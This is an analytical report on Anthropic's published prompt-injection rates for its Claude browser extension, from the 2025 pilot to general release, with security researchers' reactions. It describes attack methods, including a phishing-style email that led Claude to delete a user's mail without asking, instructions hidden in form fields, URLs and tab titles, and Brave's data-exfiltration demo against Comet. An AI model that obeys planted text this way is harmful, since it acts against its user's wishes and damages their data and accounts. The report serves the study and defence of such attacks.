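# Anthropic's August 2025 disclosure of prompt-injection rates for Claude for Chrome

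## Browser agents, prompt injection and the launch of the pilot

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets its AI model, Claude, act in the browser. A user types a request into a panel beside the web page, and Claude carries it out by opening pages, pressing buttons and filling in forms. Anthropic's blog post *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced the extension on 26 August 2025 and offered it to only 1,000 paying subscribers. Anthropic said in the post that it kept the pilot small because attackers can hijack the agent by planting instructions in web pages and emails. In the company's own tests on 123 cases, these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the extension's release on every paid plan under the name Claude in Chrome.

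### What a browser agent does

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for a user. The software shows the model the current page, the model picks an action, and the software performs it. This loop repeats with each resulting page until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that runs such an agent, describes two main ways for the model to take in a page. One is a screenshot, which preserves the layout but makes small targets, such as the days in a calendar widget, easy to miss. The other is text. A page's raw code is long (a single form field can take more than 100 lines), so some agents instead use the accessibility tree, a shorter outline that browsers keep for screen readers, in which the same field takes two or three lines. The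 model then issues short commands, such as one to type certain words into element 39. Anthropic's extension uses both screenshots and text. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, one browser permission lets Claude read the text of pages and another lets it click, type and take screenshots.

This matters for security because a web page contains much that human visitors never see, such as white text on a white background and hidden form fields. Anthropic's testers also planted instructions in web addresses and tab titles, which people rarely read but an agent may well process.

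An agent also retains what it has read, at least for the length of a task. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems keep a running history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and answers at each step. The model needs this history to plan its next move, so a card number from one site is still available when the agent fills in a text box on another.

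The agent also acts as the user. Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, a help page from the autumn of 2025, describes Claude as working with "your permissions, your logins, and your context". If the user is signed in to an email account, a company's expense system and a shop, so is Claude, and its clicks reach those sites from the user's own browser. Other designs keep the agent more separate from the user's accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, runs in a browser on a separate virtual computer, and the user has to take over that browser to sign in to a site. The agent can then use that account too, but an extension in someone's everyday browser starts with the user's existing logins.

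### Why planted text can take control

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the system will read the CV. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the kind that threatens browser agents.

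Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that has a reliable fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written website runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the website's own command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent place to put a barrier. A model predicts what comes next in a single sequence of text that includes both the user's request and the web page, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they should limit what a fooled model can do.

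Developers label each stretch of text with its source, such as the system's operator, the user or an outside tool, and train the model to give the labels different authority. A web page arrives as tool output, which the model is supposed to use as information and never obey. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe on a model's internal activations, using identical passages that differed only in their labels so that it measured only how the model represents a text's source. When they applied the probe to text whose style and label disagreed, text written the way a user writes registered as coming from the user even when it was labelled as tool output. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether an attack would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70%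 where it was highest.

That result refines the National Cyber Security Centre's account. Some boundary exists, but the model infers it from cues that an attacker controls. The six models in the paper's main attack tests all came from OpenAI, so its percentages do not carry over to Claude. However, Anthropic's current safety page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, describes the same failure, warning that Claude may interpret malicious instructions in a page as legitimate requests from the user.

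Any system that reads untrusted text is vulnerable to prompt injection. In November 2025, Anthropic gave two reasons why browsing increases the risk. A browser agent can encounter malicious instructions in far more places, since every page, embedded document and advertisement could contain them. It can also do far more if it follows them, because a browser lets it send, buy, download and delete things.

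### The "mailbox hygiene" email

Anthropic's announcement describes one successful test attack that involves no stolen password or malicious software. The attacker sends the user an email that looks like a notice from the user's employer. In it, the attacker asks for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and adds that no further confirmation is required.

Later, Claude works through the user's inbox, which requires opening the messages. The text of the notice enters Claude's context alongside the user's request, and both read like instructions. Claude follows the notice and deletes the user's emails without asking first, describing the deletion as "requested by the security team". The line about confirmation was evidently meant to keep Claude from asking, since that was the user's last chance to notice what was happening.

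Anthropic compares the trick to phishing, in which a criminal poses as a bank or an employer to fool a person. Here the target is the agent, and the user in Anthropic's test may never have read the email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the same change in attacks on that company's own browser, where the attacker targets the agent operating in the browser instead of the human or the browser's code.

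Anthropic reported that its new safeguards stopped this particular attack. Claude now described the message as a suspicious security email that appeared to be a phishing attempt, and left the inbox alone. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a command because it knows the text came from outside from a model that refuses because the text resembles an attack it has learned to recognise. Only the first ability would protect against new attacks, because an attacker can get past the second by changing the wording enough. Claude's remark seems closer to the second. One sentence of output is weak evidence for either, so this example is little guide to whether Claude would resist a different malicious email.

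### Rivals on sale, and a warning from Brave

Anthropic had offered developers a more general "computer use" capability since October 2024, in which Claude worked from a view of the user's screen, but by August 2025 other companies were already selling browser agents to consumers. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its browser Comet in July to subscribers paying $200 a month. Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* (2025) reported that Comet's assistant could send an email or buy a product on request. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent broadly, to its Pro, Plus and Team subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) warned that a malicious prompt hidden in a web page could trick the agent into sharing private data or taking a harmful action on a site where the user had logged in. Even with safeguards such as confirmation before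 consequential actions, OpenAI judged the product's overall risk higher than that of its predecessors.

On 20 August, six days before Anthropic's announcement, the browser company Brave publicly demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet. Brave had been examining rival products while building its own agent, which gives it a commercial interest in the comparison, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, the browser passed text from the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Anyone able to comment on a public forum could therefore write instructions for visitors' agents. In the demonstration, the user only asked for a summary, but a planted comment led Comet to collect private information from other sites, including an email account where the user was signed in,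 and post it where the attacker could read it. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

Browsers have long restricted how sites read each other's data through the same-origin policy. A script running on a page from one origin may not read data from a page of another, and two pages share an origin only if the protocol, host name and port number in their addresses all match. This is why an open forum tab cannot read an open bank tab. The policy has never applied to users, who may copy anything between sites. A browser agent moves data between sites as a user does, so the browser allows it, but text on a page can influence what the agent does. Wang and colleagues describe the injected text as in effect a script for the agent. They also point out that data can leak without an attacker, for example when an agent summarises everything visible on a page that embeds another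 site and writes the summary into a box on the outer page.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity introduced a first fix two days later, which a retest found incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. After publication, Chaikin and Sahib added a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack. The marketing news site PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying the company had fixed the problem. The two statements can both be true if the company meant the specific exploit and the note meant the class of attack. This difference between fixing one exploit and stopping the whole class recurs with prompt injection generally.

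### The terms of the pilot

Anthropic offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). Applicants joined a waitlist, and the company asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive.

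Several restrictions applied inside the extension:

- Users decided which websites Claude could access and could withdraw permission at any time.
- Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. An experimental autonomous mode dropped most of these questions but kept some protection for the most sensitive actions.
- Anthropic blocked whole categories of site: financial services, adult content and pirated content.
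- New system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives before the user's request, told it how to handle sensitive data. Anthropic was also starting to test classifiers, separate models that flag suspicious instructions or unusual requests for data.

Anthropic also advised users to start with sites they trusted, keep in mind what was visible on the screen, and avoid using the extension on sites involving financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that any such extension could be safe, but in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), published the same day, he pointed out that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode and that the default settings kept the user much more involved.

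These measures protect against some attacks better than others. Blocking banking sites keeps a hijacked agent away from the most obvious money, though Anthropic later relaxed that rule, and Claude now asks permission before it opens a financial site. Email stayed open, and Anthropic's own staff had found Claude helpful for drafting replies. But an inbox is full of text written by strangers, and it also receives login codes from other services. The Comet demonstration used such a code to take over an account. Site permissions do little to stop attacks by email, because the user trusts the mail site and the attacker's message arrives through it. The remaining safeguard is the confirmation prompt, but SiliconANGLE raised the familiar objection that people who see too many prompts begin to click through them.

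### Why launch at all, and why so small

Anthropic argued for launching the pilot by calling browser-using AI "inevitable", because so much work happens in browsers and Claude would be substantially more useful if it could act there. It said the safety work was urgent because agents from other companies were already appearing. It also hoped to share what it learned with developers building browser agents on its models.

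Anthropic's strongest argument for the pilot was that internal testing could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the forms that malicious content takes in practice, and that attackers keep inventing new forms. Real use would supply examples for training the models and the classifiers, and would show what kinds of permission people wanted. The arguments from inevitability and competition are weaker because neither shows that one more agent makes anybody safer.

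Anthropic kept the pilot small because, according to the same post, some vulnerabilities still had to be fixed before general release. It wanted to consider a wider range of attacks and bring their success rates much closer to zero, and it promised to extend access gradually as the safeguards improved.

The two sets of reasons conflict somewhat. A thousand willing testers who have nothing sensitive on their machines and are told to keep to trusted sites are a sensible group to expose to a risky product, but they will probably meet fewer real attacks than the general public would. Such a pilot can reveal a lot about how people use an agent and which prompts annoy them, but less about what determined attackers will try once there are enough users to be worth attacking. Anthropic gave no estimate of how many real injections its testers would encounter.

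## The rates Anthropic reported and how security researchers reacted

### The main test

Anthropic reported that prompt-injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. These rates come from red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. Anthropic used 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The "mailbox hygiene" email was one of the attacks that worked.

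Claude ran in autonomous mode throughout the tests, so it did not ask for approval of most steps. This is a reasonable way to test an agent because it measures how the software performs when nobody is there to catch a mistake. However, someone using the default settings could not determine their own risk from these rates.

The 23.6% baseline is also a little ambiguous. Anthropic describes it in the body of the announcement as browser use "without our safety mitigations", but in the chart caption as having "only previous safety mitigations". If the caption is right, Claude already had some protection in the baseline run, and an unprotected model might have done worse. Anthropic did not identify the earlier safeguards. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025), published the same month for Claude Opus 4.1, describes training the model to recognise injections and using detectors that can halt it when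 they spot one. The earlier safeguards may have been similar.

### Attacks that only an agent would notice

Anthropic ran a separate "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, and the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic named three of the hiding places. The first is a form field that the browser doesn't display but that is still in the page's Document Object Model, the browser's internal tree of everything on a page. The second is the text of a web address, much of which can be chosen by whoever creates the link. The third is the tab title, which the page's creator chooses.

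The 0% is a good result on a narrow problem. Anthropic developed safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the test mainly shows that it could block attacks it already knew about. Instructions hidden in these places are also easier to catch than most. A tab title rarely needs to contain a command, and software could remove hidden fields before the page reaches the model, though Anthropic did not explain what it did. Email is harder because ordinary emails are full of requests, many of which the user wants Claude to act on.

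It's also unclear how many attempts the 0% covers. The smallest number of attempts that can produce a rate of 35.7% is 14, with five successes. An attack that works one time in five would fail 14 times in a row about 4% of the time, so a set that small could not rule out a substantial remaining risk, though a set of several hundred could.

### What might have lowered the rate

Anthropic listed several safeguards but did not report how much each contributed to the fall from 23.6% to 11.2%. Some can't have contributed much, because most confirmation prompts were off in autonomous mode, and site permissions would have helped only if an attack sent Claude to a site the tester had not approved.

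That leaves the blocked sites, the new system prompts and possibly the classifiers, which work differently. If the extension enforces a block on financial sites, an attacker can't get around it by manipulating Claude, because the block doesn't depend on how Claude interprets the page. A system prompt is only more text for Claude to weigh, and the attacker's text in the same context can contradict it. A classifier is a second model that an attacker has to fool as well as Claude. Anthropic said it had "begun to build and test" classifiers, so they may or may not have been running when it measured the 11.2% rate.

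How far to trust the improvement depends on which defenses produced it. If most of it came from blocking sites, it should hold up when attacks are reworded, but only for attacks that need those sites. If most of it came from the system prompt, an attacker who knew about the prompt might be able to reverse some of it.

### The comparison with computer use

Anthropic called 11.2% a meaningful improvement over its existing computer-use tool, which had no dedicated browser interface. According to the chart's caption, the new safeguards brought the browser rate "below computer use levels". This implies that the older tool's rate on the test was between 11.2% and 23.6%, and that without the safeguards the extension would have been no safer than the older tool, and probably less safe.

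Three months earlier, the company had published prevention scores for computer use, where higher is better. Anthropic reported that its safeguards raised Claude Opus 4's score from 71% to 89% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 69% to 86%, which means that attack success rates fell from 29% to 11% and from 31% to 14%. The test used around 600 scenarios, including coding platforms, web browsers and email, according to the system card passage that Willison quoted in May 2025. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported in August only that susceptibility was "very similar" to Opus 4's.

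With safeguards, attacks on Opus 4 using a computer had already succeeded about 11% of the time, almost the same rate as for the new browser product. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim of an improvement, because the scenarios were different and the August attacks may have been harder. An attack success rate means little outside the test that produced it, so only the comparison within the August test supports the claim that the extension was safer than the older tool.

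### What 123 cases can support

The 11.2% attack success rate can't be the share of successes in a single run of all 123 test cases, because 13 successes would give 10.6% and 14 would give 11.4%. The 23.6% rate is consistent with a single run, in which 29 attacks succeeded. Anthropic may have run each case several times, in which case it would have needed at least four complete passes to get 11.2% (55 successes in 492 attempts). It may instead have dropped some cases or averaged the rates of the 29 scenarios.

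If each case is treated as one independent trial, the 95% confidence intervals are about 17–32% without the new safeguards and 7–18% with them. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the safeguards did nothing, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such tests. Assuming independent trials, the improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

The assumption is generous, because the 123 cases were grouped into 29 scenarios. If the cases in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 29 trials than to 123. If they always do, the intervals widen to about 12–42% and 4–27%, which leaves some doubt about whether there was an improvement. Running each case more often would reduce the noise from Claude's variability, but it would not add new kinds of attack. The intervals also don't account for the larger problem that real attackers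 may try things outside the 29 scenarios.

The other calculation is for repeated attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | At 23.6% per attempt | At 11.2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 74% | 45% |
| 10 | 93% | 70% |
| 20 | over 99% | 91% |

Halving the rate roughly doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs, from about four to about nine. That hinders an attacker if each attempt is expensive, but sending nine emails costs almost nothing.

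Real attempts are not independent, so the 70% could be too high or too low. The 11.2% is an average over different attacks. If a ninth of them always worked and the rest never did, an attacker who kept repeating the same one would have an 11% chance of success however often they tried. But an attacker who switched to a different attack after each failure would eventually find one that worked, and could then use it on every user. The 70% is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly the risk from a modest rate can grow with repeated attempts.

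### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic didn't name the model it tested or give the number of runs per case. The May scores had differed by model. Without safeguards, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 prevented 74% of attacks, more than either of its successors. Anthropic gave more detail in November 2025, when it broke down its next set of results by model, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each rate.

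The reported rates also don't show how severe the successful attacks were. Deleting an inbox, leaking a password and opening a pointless web page might each count as one success, so a safeguard that stopped only trivial attacks could lower the rate as much as one that stopped only ruinous ones. Anthropic gave deleted files, stolen data and financial transactions as examples of possible harm but did not report how often each kind occurred.

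The most useful missing result is the success rate with confirmations on, since that was how most people were supposed to use the extension. This would have been harder to measure because it depends on people as well as software. If every successful attack had to get past a confirmation prompt, the 11.2% rate would fall to about 2% if users wrongly approved one prompt in five, but only to about 10% if they approved nine in ten. Testers could still have measured how often attacks trigger a prompt, which would have set a limit on how much the prompts could help.

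Anthropic also gave no figures in the announcement for false alarms or for ordinary tasks that Claude failed to finish because of the new safeguards. An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, so a lower rate is an improvement only if Claude can still do its job.

### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", responded within hours. He called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and wrote that, without completely reliable protection, he had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea (Willison, 2025). He had said much the same about the computer-use scores in May, calling one attack in ten getting through "still really bad".

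Slightly better numbers would probably not have satisfied Willison. On 25 August, the day before the announcement, he discussed Brave's demonstration against Comet in one of the posts on browser agents collected on his weblog (Willison, 2026). Brave had suggested that the browser should clearly separate the user's instructions from the contents of the page. Willison replied that nobody had yet found a convincing way to do this, and that he strongly expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". But in the same post he praised CaMeL, a research design that firmly limits what untrusted text can make an agent do, as a credible approach to prompt injection.

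Willison also didn't think it reasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about the security risks. The confirmation prompts and site permissions that Anthropic called its first line of defence rely on those decisions. A user asked to approve a click may not know that a hidden line of text prompted it. If Willison is right, the default settings add less safety than they appear to, and the lack of results with confirmations turned on matters even more.

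He was kinder about Anthropic itself, crediting it for devoting most of its post and its support article to the risks. He called its approach "the most open-eyed I've seen yet", though it still felt doomed to him. He also acknowledged significant demand for this kind of automation and said he disliked being the one to discourage it.

### Is half as many successful attacks any safer?

Programmers argued the same question on the discussion site Hacker News, where the user davidbarker (2025) posted the announcement under the title *Claude for Chrome*. Most of the 218 comments were pseudonymous, so their writers' expertise is hard to judge, but several sharpened the dispute.

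The 11.2% rate applies only when Claude meets an attack, and most pages contain none. How often users are hijacked therefore also depends on how often they meet attacks, which Anthropic had not measured. A commenter called zaphirplane misread the rate as one hijacking in every ten page views, which would make a hijacking almost certain over a week or a month of browsing. Another commenter, mark242, compared the attacks to targeted phishing and thought 11% was not that terrible, since it would be easier to train Claude not to fall for tricks than to train his parents. But every copy of Claude shares the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one user's agent has a good chance of working on another's, whereas a parent who falls for a scam does so once, on one account.

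The best defence of partial protection came from parhamn, who pointed out that nobody could release an operating system if it had to be free of unknown flaws. On this view, Anthropic was at an early stage of a familiar process in which companies release software, attackers find holes, and developers patch them, with tolerable results. In reply, asgraham argued that finding an unknown flaw in an operating system takes intensive research and expertise, while a prompt injection requires "only the ability to write". Perplexity's trouble in fixing Comet also suggests that patches work less well against prompt injection than against ordinary coding errors.

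A partial reduction still helps, especially when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. In Anthropic's email example, a user who reads Claude's warning about phishing may delete the message and block the sender, so the attacker may not get ten tries. Classifiers could help in a similar way if Anthropic used an attack flagged in one browser to protect the others. Much of this benefit disappears in autonomous mode with nobody watching. An attacker who posts an attack on a public page also doesn't need a second try at any particular person, because each new visitor's agent is another attempt.

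Anthropic's argument for a small pilot also has some force here. The company claimed only that a limited trial would help lower the 11.2% rate, not that the rate was good enough for a public release. A pilot should be judged by its total expected harm. If the 11.2% rate held and one in a hundred of the 1,000 testers met an injection, there would be about one hijacking. If every tester met one, there would be about 112. One hijacking could be acceptable given what Anthropic learned, provided that the testers understood the risk and had little to lose, but 112 would be hard to defend.

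It may have been unfair for testers to bear that risk, even though Anthropic disclosed it. In davidbarker's thread, whatevertrevor argued that a shop can't sell tomatoes with a 10% chance of causing food poisoning, even if it prints the chance on the label. The analogy overstates the danger because most web pages are harmless, but a warning still doesn't relieve the seller of responsibility. A warning helps only people who can act on it, and Willison doubted that ordinary users could. Limiting the pilot to 1,000 applicants temporarily eased this problem, but a general release would bring it back.

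The creator of Browser Use, a rival automation tool, joined the discussion as gregpr07 and said he was stuck on the same choice between safety and freedom. He still favoured running the agent in a sandboxed browser, separate from the user's own, because malicious text was so easy to inject. A sandbox would limit the damage but would not make the model harder to fool, and the agent would lose access to the existing logins that make an extension convenient.

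Willison and Anthropic agreed that an 11.2% attack success rate was too high for general use, but disagreed about whether more testing and training could lower it enough. A lower score on the same 123 cases would not settle the disagreement, because Anthropic could train Claude to resist those attacks without making it resist new ones. Tests in which attackers revise their methods after each failure would give better evidence.

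### Willison tries the extension

In October 2025, Willison wrote that he would not trust any browser agent until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating". He complained that the main defence of OpenAI's new browser, Atlas, seemed to be expecting the user to watch it carefully at all times. On 22 December he reported his first success with a browser agent on a real problem, using Anthropic's extension.

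Files in one folder of Willison's website carried a setting that let pages on other sites load them, and he couldn't remember where he had configured it. He suspected Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, but found its control panel hard to navigate. He signed in, opened the Claude panel and described the problem. Claude found the rule in 1 minute 45 seconds. He called it "a very positive experience", but he had watched Claude "like a hawk" and remained deeply sceptical of browser agents because of prompt injection.

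Willison had picked a fairly safe task. Claude only had to find a setting, not change one, and a private control panel contains far less text from strangers than an inbox or a forum does. A hijacked agent might have altered how his website worked, but Willison knew enough to recognise a wrong click, and the job was short enough to watch from start to finish. Claude saved him from searching the menus, but he still had to pay attention, which someone handing over an hour of email would hope to avoid.

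## How the measured rates changed between the pilot and general release

### Access grew before the evidence did

Anthropic had opened the extension to every paying subscriber as a beta four days before Willison reported his success. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the company expanded the pilot from 1,000 Max subscribers to 10,000 on 16 September 2025, then opened the extension to the rest of the Max waitlist on 29 September, all Max subscribers on 24 November, and the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. The general release of 26 August 2026 therefore gave access to few new people. Its main change was to let Claude act without asking for approval each time.

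Anthropic increased the number of testers tenfold in September but did not publish new rates for the extension until the November expansion, so outsiders had only the August results until then. If each user met attacks as often as before and the attacks succeeded at the same rate, ten times as many testers would mean ten times as many hijackings. Users also had less reason to watch Claude work. From late September, the extension could notify them when Claude needed permission, so they could work on something else. From November, they could schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without further questions.

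### The November 2025 test

For the November results, Anthropic used an automated adaptive attacker that tries and combines injection techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Each environment is a set of web pages into which the software inserts the attacker's text while Claude is working. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, the rates count only attacks that a model encountered. Models take different routes through a website, and some never open the page that holds the injection, which doesn't show that they would have resisted it.

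The "old safeguards" in the results are those of the August launch.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The launch safeguards (middle column) reduced the attack success rate by surprisingly little compared with August, when they cut it by about 53%. In these results, they cut it by about 22% for the two Sonnet models, 8% for Haiku 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.5. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the last two reductions could be due to chance.

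The two tests differ in too many ways to show that the August result was wrong. They used different attacks, and if blocking sites produced much of the August reduction, it would have little effect in a test set on permitted sites. But an attacker that keeps trying different techniques is more realistic than a fixed list of attacks, and the safeguards that the first testers relied on gave little protection against that attacker.

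The new safeguards did far better, cutting the rate by 80% to 86% for all four models. They included a rewritten system prompt, a better classifier for incoming content, and changes to how Claude is steered after the classifier flags something. Anthropic had also trained Opus 4.5 on simulated web pages containing injections, rewarding it for recognising and refusing them. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5's rate was 8.0% and Sonnet 4.5's was 13.8%. The training probably explains some of that gap, though the models also differ in other ways.

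The 1.4% rate that Anthropic led with applied only to users who chose Opus 4.5. Since 15 October the extension had defaulted to Haiku 4.5, the fastest model on offer and the one with the highest rate in the test. The rates are per attempt, and Anthropic didn't report in how many environments the attacker succeeded at least once in its 100 tries. The company wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". It also said that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

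### The test gets too easy

The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reported results from a larger version of the test, with 389 scenarios and 10 attempts in each. A program inside each environment now checked whether the attack had worked, whereas another model, Haiku 4.5, had graded the November test. Haiku 4.5 rarely missed a successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as a success, so the November rates may be slightly too high.

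Anthropic now reported two rates: the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Against Opus 4.5 without safeguards or extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting), 5.1% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 16.2% of scenarios. If the ten attempts in each scenario had been independent, the second figure would have been about 40%. Attacks therefore tended to work repeatedly in a few scenarios and not at all in the rest, so assuming independence overstates how much an attacker gains by retrying in the same scenario. A low average can also hide a few scenarios in which Claude is easy to fool.

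Prompt injections against Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.49% of attempts without safeguards or extended thinking, and in 0.08% with the updated safeguards, or about three of 3,890 attempts. The updated safeguards let through slightly more attacks than the previous ones for all three models tested, though for Opus 4.6 the difference was only three successful attacks with the updated safeguards against one with the previous ones. But the updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. That looks worthwhile, because users have less reason to ignore or switch off a safeguard that seldom interrupts them.

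Other results for Opus 4.6 suggested that the browser test had become too easy. VentureBeat, a technology news site, pointed out that the rates depended heavily on the setting. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking but no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attacks succeeded in 78.6% of the test cases within 200 attempts. Anthropic had obtained a stronger attacker for the computer-use test after an earlier one stopped finding weaknesses in Opus 4.5. It did the same for the browser test three months later.

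### Professional attackers

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) reported near-zero rates on the old browser test and introduced a new one. Professional red-teamers had searched for attacks that worked in more complex web environments, revising them as they went. Anthropic selected 129 environments, excluded them from the training of the models it was testing, and allowed 10 attempts in each.

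Without safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 23.6% in August 2025 to 31.5% against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of environments. Safeguards reduced these rates to 0.5% of attempts and 3.9% of environments. Against Sonnet 4.6, 23.6% of attempts succeeded even with safeguards, coincidentally the same as the August 2025 rate without them.

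Anthropic repeated the test with updated safeguards in its June system card for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, added results for that model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in May | Safeguards in June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 1.16% |
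| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | – | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | – | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | – | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 gives the clearest evidence that the safeguards improved, because neither the model nor the attacks changed between May and June. The main doubt is whether these particular attacks influenced the new safeguards. Anthropic says it adds attacks that succeed against a current model to a library that informs later safeguards and models. It kept the 129 environments out of the models' training, but it has not said whether the people who developed the safeguards had seen the attacks.

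The models' own resistance improved less steadily. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet without safeguards attackers succeeded against it about 30 times as often. It also did much worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, whose rate was 5.9% in May. Users can't assume that a newer or more capable model is harder to fool. Some of the comparisons are slightly unfair, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and other models may have weaknesses that nobody looked for.

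The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, but noted that the 0% holds only with the full safeguards turned on. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. If the environments were a random sample of the attacks Claude might face, finding no successes in 129 with the safeguards on would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of environments. But they are not a random sample, and no such calculation can account for new kinds of attack.

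### The rates at general release

Anthropic published two sets of results when it made the extension generally available in August 2026. One came from a test that Anthropic traced back to the pilot. No attack in that test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. It seems to have been the adaptive test of November 2025, since Anthropic explained how the new results differed from the November ones. Anthropic did not publish a rerun of the original 123 cases, so nobody outside the company can say how far the 11.2% rate has fallen on those cases.

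The other results came from attacks written by professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5. With all current safeguards, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and described them all as low-severity, which addresses one of the gaps in the 2025 disclosure.

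Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards it had in November 2025, and the attack success rate was 16.7%. Nine months earlier, it had reported 1.4% for the same model.

Two changes in method make the results hard to compare directly, but neither can explain a twelvefold rise. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 without extended thinking in November and with it in 2026. In the February test, turning on extended thinking raised the model's unprotected rate only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Anthropic also changed the grader, because the November one was no longer available. The new grader, backed by manual review, produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the rate.

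That leaves the attacks. The three tests of Opus 4.5 with its November safeguards show how much they matter:

| Test | Source of the attacks | No safeguards | November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated, known techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Automated, known techniques | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| August 2026 | Professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The November safeguards stopped more than four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked when an automated system recombined known techniques, but only about one in twenty when people devised new attacks. Similarly, the August 2025 launch safeguards halved the attack success rate in the test Anthropic published with them, but reduced it much less in the next test. Both published rates were accurate for their tests but poorly predicted how well the safeguards would work against a better attacker.

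When Anthropic opened the beta extension to all paying subscribers in December 2025, its most recent published rates ran from 1.4% to 2.4%. In hindsight, a skilled attacker using the methods of mid-2026 could have expected about one attempt in six to work, even on the best-protected model. Internal tests can't show whether anyone was attacking users that skilfully.

The same caution applies to the current rates of 0% to 0.3%, which also come from running the newest safeguards against the current test. There are three reasons to expect these results to hold up better. First, the attacks came from professionals this time. Second, the models have become more resistant to attacks. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 less than a quarter as often as against Opus 4.5 on the same test. Third, and probably most important, Anthropic no longer relies only on detecting malicious text.

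### Checking what Claude is about to do

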